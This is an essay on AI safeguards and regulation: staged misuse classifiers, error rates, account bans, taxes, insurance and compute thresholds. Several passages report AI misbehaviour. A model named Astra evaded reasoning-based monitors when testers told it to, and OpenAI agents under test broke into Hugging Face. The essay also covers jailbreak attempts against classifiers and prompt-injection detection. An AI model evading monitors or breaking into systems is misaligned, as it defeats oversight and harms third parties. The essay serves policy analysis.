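Checking in stages also saves compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system whose first stage is a probe, a very small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. The probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which considers the question and the answer together. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with almost 24% for Anthropic's first version.

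*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that the first stage of an earlier design sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing one conversation in ten would be intolerable for users, but a flag at the first stage only triggers a further check.

Providers also have to watch what a model does when it acts as an agent, using software tools to complete tasks with little supervision. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors all tool use by the released model for signs of misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

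But OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour or poorer detection. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but this is less reassuring because the monitors have also become less reliable.

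### Published error rates

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on its own tests. The first version cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

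Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as the flag rate on real traffic, which would include correct flags as well as false ones. The false positive rate is just under 0.05% if misuse is very rare, but it would be about 0.025% if half the flags were correct.

The false negative rate is much less certain. One weakness in 198,000 attempts does not mean one missed harmful conversation in 198,000, because a person who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no single method that defeated an intermediate version's safeguards on every test question, but experts outside the programme found one.

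CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI's figure has a similar limitation because the tests did not account for users who reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who tried 53 times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one prompt past the monitor. Suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts could therefore matter more than a small improvement in the monitor.

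Regulators also need to know what a provider counts as a detection. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that scans the material an AI agent reads for hidden malicious instructions, which is a different problem from misuse by the agent's own user. In a single test run, the system had a detection rate of 94.77% and a false positive rate of 11.70% under one way of scoring its decisions, and rates of 0.80% and 1.51% under another. The system sent 68.5% of the test traffic to a reviewer, and the higher figures appear to count those referrals as detections. Two providers could therefore publish the same error rates even if one blocked misuse automatically and the other left nearly every decision to its staff.

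### A rare harm among 10 million conversations

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is very rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of its flags would be correct.

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
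|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The 0.38% and 0.05% rates match Anthropic's two versions, but the number of harmful conversations is invented. If 10,000 conversations were harmful instead of 100, almost half the flags would be correct even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose human reviewers look at all 10,095 flagged conversations in the second row, recognise 95% of the harmful ones and clear 99% of the harmless ones. They would correctly confirm about 90 conversations as harmful and wrongly confirm 100. The share of flags that are correct would rise from under 1% before review to 47% after it, while overall detection would fall from 95% to 90%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the harmless conversations that a classifier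 flags tend to be the ones that look most like misuse. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 840 hours, or a month's work for five people.

Whether 10,000 false flags are too many depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it blocks a single answer, and this costs a harmless user the equivalent of $1, the false flags cost $10,000 in total. The classifier is then worth using if each of the 95 harmful conversations it stops would have done more than about $105 of damage. If the provider instead closes an account that the user needs for work, and this costs the user $500, the threshold rises to about $53,000 per harmful conversation. A provider can reasonably refuse an answer on weak evidence but should require much better evidence before it bans anyone.

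### What the misuse counts measure

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. The 11.4 million includes accounts of people who did nothing harmful with the model, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or its rules on which regions it serves.

The appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.4% of bans were wrong, but this is probably too low because some people will open another account or use another service instead of appealing. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 11% of bans were wrong, or 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

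In the same months of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and overturned 1,000 of those bans after 35,000 appeals. Over the following year, bans rose more than sixteenfold and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Bans may have risen because misuse grew, because there were more users, or because the company did more to find violations. Appeals may have succeeded more often because bans became less accurate or because Anthropic became more willing to admit mistakes.

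Even counts of a narrower offence are hard to compare. AI companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, over eight times Anthropic's 15,079. The two companies have different products, numbers of users and methods of detection, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's users behave worse.

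OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that such data may not be comparable across services or periods. It explains that removing an item and closing the account behind it count as two actions. The number of actions can therefore be higher than the number of violations.

### Use that no provider sees

Monitoring is technically possible in much of the commercial market. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of deployed models and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use. But he found them ready only where the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about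 the other two.

Openly released models are harder to monitor. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. No provider can see those conversations or close a user's account. Users can also retrain the model in ways that remove its built-in safeguards.

Suppose 30 of the 100 harmful conversations move to open models. If the provider still detects 95% of the remaining 70, it catches about 66. The false negative rate across all 100 has risen from 5% to about a third, although the classifier works as well as before. Blocking people may cause some of them to switch to open models, and the most determined are probably the most likely to do so.

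Privacy limits what providers can inspect even on their own systems. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology. In the worked example, reviewers would read about 105 harmless people's conversations for every harmful one the classifier caught. Some of those people will have asked about an illness or a legal problem. A provider could show reviewers only short extracts, but reviewers would then have less context for judging intent.

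Finally, AI may cause harm before public release, when there are no customers to monitor. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this (*Path to Astra*). A rule that requires monitoring only after release would not have required those safeguards during the test. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to internal use of Astra, with staff on call who can stop a task.

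### Incident reports, liability and insurance

Incident reporting comes closer to measuring actual harm. But the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for models classified as posing systemic risk, so regulators will get fewer reports about the models whose risk they may have underestimated.

A provider can report only the incidents it hears about and connects to its system. If companies report 40 incidents one year and 80 the next, harm may have doubled, or the companies may have become better at tracing it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list incident reporting among the regulatory tools that are still hard to put into practice, partly because the necessary institutions are new. They suggest that tax revenue could pay for a public database of mental-health incidents involving chatbots. The database would be more useful if doctors and families could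 add cases too.

Legal liability also depends on harm having occurred. It is weak when the damage could exceed the developer's assets, and compulsory insurance is one possible remedy.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Without insurance it can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. If the law required it to insure against the full harm, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would then save the developer $50 million a year, as long as the insurer could verify it. If the insurer could not, the premium would stay the same. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

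*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect clients, charge careful ones less, set conditions and refuse cover. But critics have found cases of insurers charging too little to win business, or encouraging clients to meet formal requirements instead of reducing risk. Trout argues that insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers, because the market gives firms little incentive to prevent them.

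For AI, Trout favours requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in this market, although he says the company did not fund the research.

Insurers have few past AI disasters to base premiums on, so they would have to judge developers by their models and precautions. Compulsory insurance would therefore bring back classification by characteristics, done by insurers instead of officials. Insurers would lose money on their mistakes, which gives them a reason to classify well, but only if they could pay for a disaster.

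### Would a tax on use be a tax on harm?

American politicians have recently proposed many taxes on AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans that range from taxes on the tokens that models process to a tax on the energy data centres use. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on a bill that would spend the revenue from a token tax on housing, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists taxes on chips, data, revenue and automation, without recommending one approach.

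Some of these proposals are clearly based on characteristics. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a 50% stake in AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that the bill's definition is broad enough to include Tesla and Dell. A company's obligation would depend on its industry and size, regardless of how people used its products.

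A token tax looks more like an outcome-based rule because it depends on measured use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging a percentage of what customers pay for tokens. The company that supplies the computing power would check the number of tokens. If that failed, the authority would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model provider's system directly. The token check would work less well where the model provider runs its own data centres, since the company checking the count would also owe the tax. The paper leaves the problem of people running models on their own machines for future research.

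However, a token tax meant to reduce misuse can deter the wrong people even when it is perfectly measured, like the taxes on harmful goods that Kang studied. Suppose the 100 harmful conversations do $50,000 of damage each. The total is $5 million, or 50 cents for each of the 10 million conversations, so the government charges 50 cents per conversation. A fraudster who expects to make $2,000 pays the tax and carries on, while a student who values a conversation at 30 cents gives it up. If a tenth of harmless conversations disappear and each was worth 25 cents on average, society loses about $250,000 and prevents no fraud.

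The tax is the same for everyone, but it applies to both harmless and harmful use, so it is outcome-based only if the volume of use itself causes the harm.

Electricity use is a case where this is roughly true. A data centre that draws more power can push up its neighbours' bills regardless of what its customers use it for. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's rules address a related cost, that of utilities building for demand that never appears. Large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The two charges have different bases because they target different harms.

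Irwin and colleagues propose the token tax to protect government revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers, not to remedy misuse. But they would tax only final consumption and exempt tokens that businesses buy to produce something else. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently pay no tax on those tokens, while a person chatting for fun would. The tax could still raise money to help the clerks, but it would not discourage the firm from replacing them.

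Tax revenue could also pay for better monitoring. In the worked example, reviewing every flagged conversation takes about 840 hours, which costs about $50,000 at $60 an hour. A tax of half a cent per conversation would cover that. The reviewers might deter some people, though the tax itself would be far too small to do so.

A regulator could target harm more directly by charging providers for each confirmed case of misuse. But if it relied on the providers' own counts, companies that searched harder would find more cases and pay more, so every company would have a reason to search less. Factories in Gujarat had a similar incentive to keep reported pollution low when they paid their own auditors, and independent checks on a random sample of readings were part of the solution. For AI, outside reviewers could check a random sample of the conversations that a provider's classifier had not flagged.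 If only 100 in 10 million of these were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none, so reviewers would need to concentrate on conversations that already looked suspicious.

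## Comparing compute thresholds with usage monitoring

Compute thresholds apply early but are based only on size. Usage monitoring starts later, but it measures something closer to the harm. We can use the break-even error rate (δ̂) to compare these weaknesses, after allowing for three differences between AI and the tax system that Stern studied.

### Where AI departs from the tax model

Stern's workers cannot choose how skilled they are, whereas developers choose how much compute to use. Some will spend money to stay below a threshold, for example by moving work into a stage of training that the official count leaves out. That spending is a cost of the characteristic-based rule, so it lowers δ̂. Avoidance also raises the actual error rate if risky models fall below the threshold. The threshold then becomes less accurate while having to meet a stricter standard. Using less compute usually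 produces weaker models, which partly offsets this problem.

In Stern's model, the government also measures every income perfectly, but AI providers use classifiers that miss some misuse and flag many innocent people. Missed misuse lowers reach (r), and reviewing false flags raises the monitoring cost (m). Both changes raise δ̂. Incident reports would fill only part of the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where the law requires people to report adverse vaccine reactions. They also mention an estimate that a US agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports, although they think the benefits are probably larger.

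Finally, an income tax takes part of what a person has earned, so they can normally pay it. But a charge for a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, which would bring r close to zero and raise δ̂ further.

### Cheap duties and costly ones

How much each of these matters depends on the duty the threshold triggers. The earlier worked example shows this if we treat AI models as the actors, keep its figures (π = 0.1, h = 100, r = 0.9 and m = 0.5) and change only the cost of precautions, c. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the results below are only illustrative.

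If the duty costs 2 per model (c = 2) and prevents the harm completely, the earlier formula gives

δ̂ = (0.98 + 0.5) / (9.8 + 1.8) ≈ 0.128

At the cost of 20 considered earlier, it is only 0.05. The contrast is much sharper when the only errors are false positives. A regulator that misses no risky model can impose the cheap duty on about 82% of harmless models before it does worse than usage monitoring, but it can impose the costly duty on only about 7%.

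When a duty costs little enough and is effective enough, the regulator should impose it on all models instead of sorting them. At a cost of 2, a duty on every model is better than monitoring if reach is below about 0.87. The next table therefore gives the highest error rate at which a threshold is better than monitoring, a duty on every model, and no rule.

| Change to the example | Duty costs 2 | Duty costs 20 |
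|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.050 |
| Developers spend 0.3 per model on avoidance | 0.102 | 0.038 |
| Monitoring reaches 70% of risky models | 0.155 | 0.112 |
| Monitoring reaches none of them | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The cheap duty's limit stops at 0.155 because imposing it on everyone is then the best alternative. For the costly duty, the last figure is a comparison with doing nothing, because monitoring that reaches nobody wastes money.

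Risky models are probably far rarer than one in ten. But if they are a hundred times rarer than that and each does a hundred times as much harm, the break-even rates hardly change, at 0.125 and 0.050. This keeps r at 0.9, which is generous for such large harms. If the threshold also catches only 1.5% of harmless models, it can miss about 15% of the risky ones and still break even when the duty is cheap, or 12% when it is costly. So when a threshold catches few harmless models, the cost of the duty matters much less than the false negative rate, for which there is no good estimate.

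All of this assumes that the duty works. A registration form might cost 0.1 and prevent only 0.5% of the harm, because officials occasionally notice something in time. Requiring it for every model in the original example would not be worthwhile, since it would cost 0.1 per model and prevent harm of 0.05. Requiring it only for models that a threshold flags, with 20% errors in each direction, would cost 0.026 and prevent 0.04. The form is worth imposing this way at any error rate up to about 31%, so a threshold far too inaccurate to justify a costly restriction can still justify a form. If the form prevented 5% of the harm, it should be required for every model.

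### The case for thresholds that trigger paperwork

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute thresholds on much the same ground. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. If crossing a threshold only means that a company must register its model, the worst result of a false positive is unnecessary paperwork. They would want a ban on certain deployments to rest on a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and on criteria that regulators can adapt.

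They also argue that poor scientific understanding of AI risks, a common objection to regulation, is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. It may still be a reason to postpone substantive rules.

The registration example supports the case for compute thresholds on false positives. The case is weaker on false negatives, because the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold files nothing. Regulators are no worse off than they would be without a rule, but they have the least evidence about the dangerous models that the threshold misses.

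Critics might also say that the duties are heavier than the word "paperwork" suggests. Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, including independent risk assessments and regular reports on how people use a model after release. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. This is a good answer for those three companies but a weaker one for the smaller developers that a fixed threshold will gradually reach, so a regulator who relies on it has to keep the duties light or keep raising the threshold.

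Casper and colleagues' best argument may be that liability alone gives a developer a reason to keep poor records. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers in emails and memos, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. Poor records make harm harder to prove, which lowers r. A duty to document risks takes that option away. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. A process duty attached to a characteristic can therefore make an outcome-based rule work better. Of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025, only the EU required developers to report on monitoring after release.

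### Critics who would look at use instead

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI models to vehicles. Teenagers racing small Fiats through a city at 90 miles an hour are more dangerous than experienced drivers taking large Ford F-150 trucks through it at 10, even though the trucks are more powerful. Similarly, Frazier and Reddie argue, a small model that helps to make sensitive decisions can do more harm than a huge one that stays in a laboratory. They also worry that compute thresholds will push developers towards efficient but less transparent models, or towards countries with laxer rules.

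Speed limits apply to every vehicle, as in the driving example, but most countries also require a special licence for heavy lorries because a driver's mistake does more damage in one. Regulators can likewise monitor how AI models are used and still treat those trained with the most compute differently.

Frazier and Reddie's alternative relies on training data as well as use. They want developers to disclose where the data came from, how old it is and which subjects it covers, so that a rating body can judge what a model is suited to. A model trained on records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and the clinic could learn this from a data rating. But training data is also a characteristic of the model, and a rating based on it will have its own error rate. Such a rating seems better suited to preventing unreliable medical advice than deliberate misuse, where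 the model may work exactly as the user hopes. Frazier and Reddie also accept that compute can serve as a trigger for closer scrutiny, so their position is closer to that of threshold defenders than their title suggests.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a different argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). American law supervises large banks more strictly than small ones, and this works tolerably because banks want to grow anyway. But AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball cites an open model from Cohere that, about a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

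Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. They can keep raising the threshold so that it covers only the largest firms, which already test their models, or they can leave it alone until it covers much of the industry. His objection to the first choice has been weakened by the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while one of those large firms was testing its agents. Knowing that a company runs tests is therefore not much reassurance. His objection to the second choice still holds, and it is a good reason not to attach a burdensome duty to a fixed compute threshold. Ball would still allow reporting requirements at the highest levels of compute, so his position on light duties is close to that of Casper and colleagues. They disagree mainly over whether a threshold should ever trigger more than a report.

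### Choosing what to measure

A legislature could set a threshold on quantities other than training compute. Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold and recommend starting from the purpose of the law. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can use firm size. If the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, they should use tests of those capabilities.

| Threshold based on | Example | When the figure is available | Main weakness |
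|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff or revenue | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| The model itself | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Its impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

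The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises against general measures of the developer's size, because DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. California's law, signed three months after the report, nevertheless applies its fullest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold.

A threshold also needs a figure that outsiders can check. When companies alone decide whether a law covers them, very few may comply, as happened with an earlier New York rule on AI. Officials can repeat a test of a model's capabilities, which makes the result easier to check than training compute. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

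### Filter first, then test

Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes how such a filter could work. Developers would have to test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon. Regulators would restrict a model only if the tests found such capabilities. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, regulators could raise the threshold for the next one.

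The loss formulas show why two stages can help. For the duty that costs 20, suppose the threshold misses 5% of risky models and catches 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a test costs 1 per model and misclassifies 5% of risky models and 5% of harmless ones, regardless of how the threshold classified them. These error rates are also invented.

| Rule | Loss per model |
|---|---|
| Duty on every model above the threshold | 6.00 |
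| Test every model, duty on those that fail | 4.30 |
| Charge for measured harm only | 3.30 |
| Threshold, then test, duty on those that fail | 3.24 |
| The same, with a charge for harm on all other models | 2.98 |

Using the threshold as a filter saves money on tests, and the tests spare most of the harmless models it catches from the full duty. A false positive at the first stage costs about 2 instead of 20, because it usually leads only to a test. A missed risky model still costs 80. The regulator should therefore set the threshold lower than it would if every model above it faced the full duty, as long as there are enough competent testers.

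Transformer argues that testing every model would crush start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that plainly pose no risk. The weaker part of the plan is raising the threshold after a round of tests finds no danger, because a dangerous model below the new threshold would not be tested. Raising it assumes that the next dangerous model will be larger than the last harmless one, and DeepSeek's models are a reason to doubt that.

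### Inspecting a model before release

A test between training and release is one of a wider class of rules that inspect software before it is used. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) point out in *Regulating Algorithms* that human judgement cannot be inspected in this way. A bank can hand over its lending algorithm, but not a complete description of how its loan officers will decide.

In the paper's example, a lender chooses among a risky algorithm, a conservative one and a third that nobody prefers. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, but the lender has data that give it some information in advance. A quarter of the time, the data show that a bad economy is certain. Otherwise, a good economy has a two-thirds chance. The regulator wants the conservative algorithm when a bad economy is certain and the risky one otherwise, but the lender earns more from the risky one in either case.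 The cost of inspecting an algorithm is k.

| Rule | Value to the regulator | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad result | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Inspection before release | 2.75 − k | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad result | 2.75 − k/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender always choose conservatively, because even a sensible decision can turn out badly. An inspector can instead check whether the decision was reasonable given what the lender knew. If the inspector comes only after a bad result, the threat of inspection has the same effect at a quarter of the expected cost.

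Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a milder penalty would also have led to the right choices here. Inspection is more valuable when a regulator can't find the right penalty or the firm couldn't pay it. If the firm couldn't pay, inspecting after the event is cheaper but doesn't help when the harm is irreversible.

An inspector must also be able to tell good models from bad ones. Gillis and colleagues note that regulators often see only a simplified description of a complex algorithm. If risky and conservative algorithms look alike in that description, inspection achieves nothing. This is a bigger problem for a general-purpose AI model than for a lending formula, because nobody can list everything people will ask the AI model to do.

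### Rules that lead unsafe providers to stay away

Providers often know more about their systems than an inspector can discover. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences that make use of this knowledge. A provider pays a fee to enter the market, and its licence caps its earnings at a level that depends on how its system performs on a sample of test cases.

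Suppose the fee is 10, and a provider earns 12 if its system passes and nothing if it fails. A provider whose system passes 95% of the time expects to earn 11.4, so it enters. One whose system passes 60% of the time expects to earn 7.2, so it stays out. Providers with less than about an 83% chance of passing all stay out, and the regulator doesn't have to identify them. In Slack and Ulph's model, applicants for a well-enforced disability benefit sort themselves in a similar way.

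Singh and colleagues prove that a licence can keep out all non-compliant providers and admit all compliant ones only if the test results that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. In practice, this means that randomly mixing two non-compliant systems must not produce a compliant service.

Checklists can easily fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be right more than 75% of the time for each of two groups of patients. One model is right 95% of the time for the first group and 65% for the second, and another has the reverse results, so neither complies. A provider that sends each question to one of the two at random is right 80% of the time for both groups, and passes without improving either model. A regulator could refuse a licence for any result that such mixing can produce, but it would then also refuse an honest provider whose single model is right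 80% of the time for both groups.

The mixing may not be evasion, since both groups do get 80% accuracy. A more serious limit for dangerous AI is that the scheme relies on providers knowing their own systems and responding to expected profit. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and enter.

### Checking the user

A classifier can't distinguish a security engineer from a criminal based only on a question about a flaw in a bank's software. Under a verified-access programme, the provider checks who people are and why they need a capability before unlocking it. The programme adds a characteristic-based rule for users to the monitoring of what they do.

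Suppose 10,000 people want such a capability and 100 of them are malicious. The capability is worth $100 to each honest user. Checking each person costs $20, and the check admits 90% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. If each malicious user would do less than about $3,100 of harm, the provider should give everyone access without checks. If each would do more than about $138,000, it should withhold the capability from everyone. Between those figures, it should check applicants.

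The upper limit depends heavily on the 5% figure, which is invented and would rise if criminals bought or stole verified accounts. The provider would therefore still have to monitor the people it admits. If a comparable open model is available, criminals can skip the check, and the programme mainly inconveniences engineers.

### When to wait and watch

Regulators may also have to decide whether to act now or gather evidence first. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, approaches this with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence. A regulator sees a risk score for a new technology and intervenes if the score is above a cut-off, x*. Harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′, with random variation around both averages that has a standard deviation of 1. The best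 cut-off is

x* = ln(K)/d′ + d′/2

K is the expected cost of restricting a harmless technology divided by the expected cost of permitting a harmful one. Each expected cost is the chance that the technology is of that type times the cost of the mistake. In the main example, K is about 0.18 for the duty that costs 2 and 2.25 for the duty that costs 20. With these values, Kaivanto's formula gives the following chances of intervention.

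| Evidence and duty | If the model is harmless | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence (d′ = 0.2), duty costs 2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Weak evidence, duty costs 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Strong evidence (d′ = 2), duty costs 2 | 44% | 97% |
| Strong evidence, duty costs 20 | 8% | 72% |

With weak evidence, the score makes practically no difference, and the regulator should impose the less burdensome duty on every model and the more burdensome one on none. The score can change the decision about either duty when the evidence is strong.

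Kaivanto calls the extremes red and green lights. For intermediate values of K he recommends an amber light, under which the regulator waits and monitors. The formula shows only that evidence could change the decision either way in this range, and the advice to wait is his interpretation. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is coming and little can go wrong in the meantime. Where a wrongly permitted technology does irreversible harm, society also loses the chance to decide later with better information. Kaivanto counts this loss as part of the harm from wrongly permitting the technology, which lowers K and favours acting sooner.

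The model may also explain why the debate over AI rules is so polarised. People who don't trust the science of AI risk will treat d′ as zero. Regardless of test results, they will then favour intervention if they think K is below 1 and oppose it if they think K is above 1.

One way to stay in the amber range is a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials let a firm offer a product to a limited number of people for a limited time. The small scale limits the damage from a mistake, and both sides learn. Britain's medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. Kaivanto doubts that his reasoning extends to general-purpose models, because their possible uses are too open-ended for anyone to estimate the consequences of a wrong decision. A regulator could still run a trial of one application built on such a model, or ask the provider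 to start with a small group of users and monitor what they do. Either trial has to happen before the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.
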